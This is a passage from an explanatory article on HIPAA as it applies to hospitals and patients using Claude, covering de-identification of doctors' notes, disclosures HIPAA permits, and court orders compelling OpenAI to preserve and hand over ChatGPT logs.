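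Doctors' notes can be riskier than tables because they contain details that don't belong to any standard category. A note may have no name or date but describe a ferry captain who was hurt in a collision. The note doesn't meet HIPAA's standard if the hospital leaves that detail in knowing that it identifies him. But if the hospital reasonably fails to notice the detail, it may not have violated HIPAA, even if someone later recognises the captain.

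Someone who re-identifies a patient may not have broken HIPAA either, since HIPAA doesn't bind most people. Some state laws go further. California generally prohibits anyone from re-identifying patient data that an organisation has de-identified under HIPAA, with exceptions for purposes such as research and treatment.

A hospital might remove names from patient notes so that it can use a Claude feature that the BAA doesn't cover, such as the sample Skill for prior authorization. This is legal if the hospital de-identifies the notes properly, but then neither HIPAA nor the BAA would protect them if they leaked. The hospital can reduce the risk by hiring a statistician to examine the specific data, removing unusual details from the text, and banning re-identification in its contracts.

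### Disclosures that HIPAA allows

HIPAA allows many disclosures of identifiable records without the patient's permission. In the back scan example, the woman's notes could go from her doctor to the insurer and then to Claude without her knowledge. She might consider this a loss of privacy, but it doesn't breach HIPAA as long as each organisation follows the rules.

A patient who pays the full cost of a test herself can require the provider not to tell her insurer about it for payment purposes, unless another law requires the disclosure. Few patients can afford to do this for an expensive scan.

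HIPAA also lets hospitals disclose records for court cases. If a judge orders disclosure, a hospital may hand over only the PHI the order expressly covers. If a lawyer sends a subpoena without a judge's order, the hospital generally needs evidence that the lawyer has tried to notify the patient or to get a court order protecting the records. In some circumstances, hospitals may give PHI to the police without the patient's consent.

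The limits on these disclosures can change. In 2024, HHS prohibited hospitals and insurers from handing over records for investigations into people who had sought or provided lawful reproductive care. A federal court in Texas struck down most of that rule in June 2025.

A BAA doesn't prevent legally required disclosures, so a court could order Anthropic to hand over a hospital's chats. A court can also override a company's usual deletion policy. In a copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, The New York Times and other publishers sought ChatGPT conversations as evidence of whether it reproduced their articles. On 13 May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI had normally removed deleted chats within 30 days, but the order required it to keep them, including any in which users had discussed their health.

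The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and ordinary API customers, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or API customers with zero data retention. If a nurse had pasted a patient's notes into her personal ChatGPT account that summer and deleted the chat the same day, OpenAI would still have had to keep it.

Under an agreement the judge approved in October, OpenAI no longer had to keep newly deleted chats after 26 September 2025. It still had to keep the chats it had already saved under the order and continue preserving data from accounts the publishers had identified. In November, the judge also ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million consumer conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that nearly all of them had nothing to do with the case, but a district judge upheld the order in January 2026.

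Users could not have known when they typed a message that a court would later stop OpenAI from deleting it. The publishers were not looking for medical information, and the court restricted who could see the conversations, but removing identifying details may not hide someone who has mentioned an unusual illness and the town where she lives.

Hospitals can limit how much a court could demand by storing less. Zero data retention gives the strongest protection where it is available, because Anthropic usually has no conversation to hand over. A hospital that uses Claude's chat app can instead set a short retention limit, but may have to suspend that limit if a lawsuit requires the hospital to preserve evidence. It can also negotiate a term requiring Anthropic to notify it, where the law permits, of legal demands for its data, giving it time to object.

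Consumers have less protection against subpoenas. HIPAA sets conditions on how a hospital can respond to a subpoena for a patient's record, but those conditions don't cover a copy the patient has shared with Claude. Other laws may limit who can obtain that copy from Anthropic. Someone suing the patient could also ask the court to make her produce her chats.
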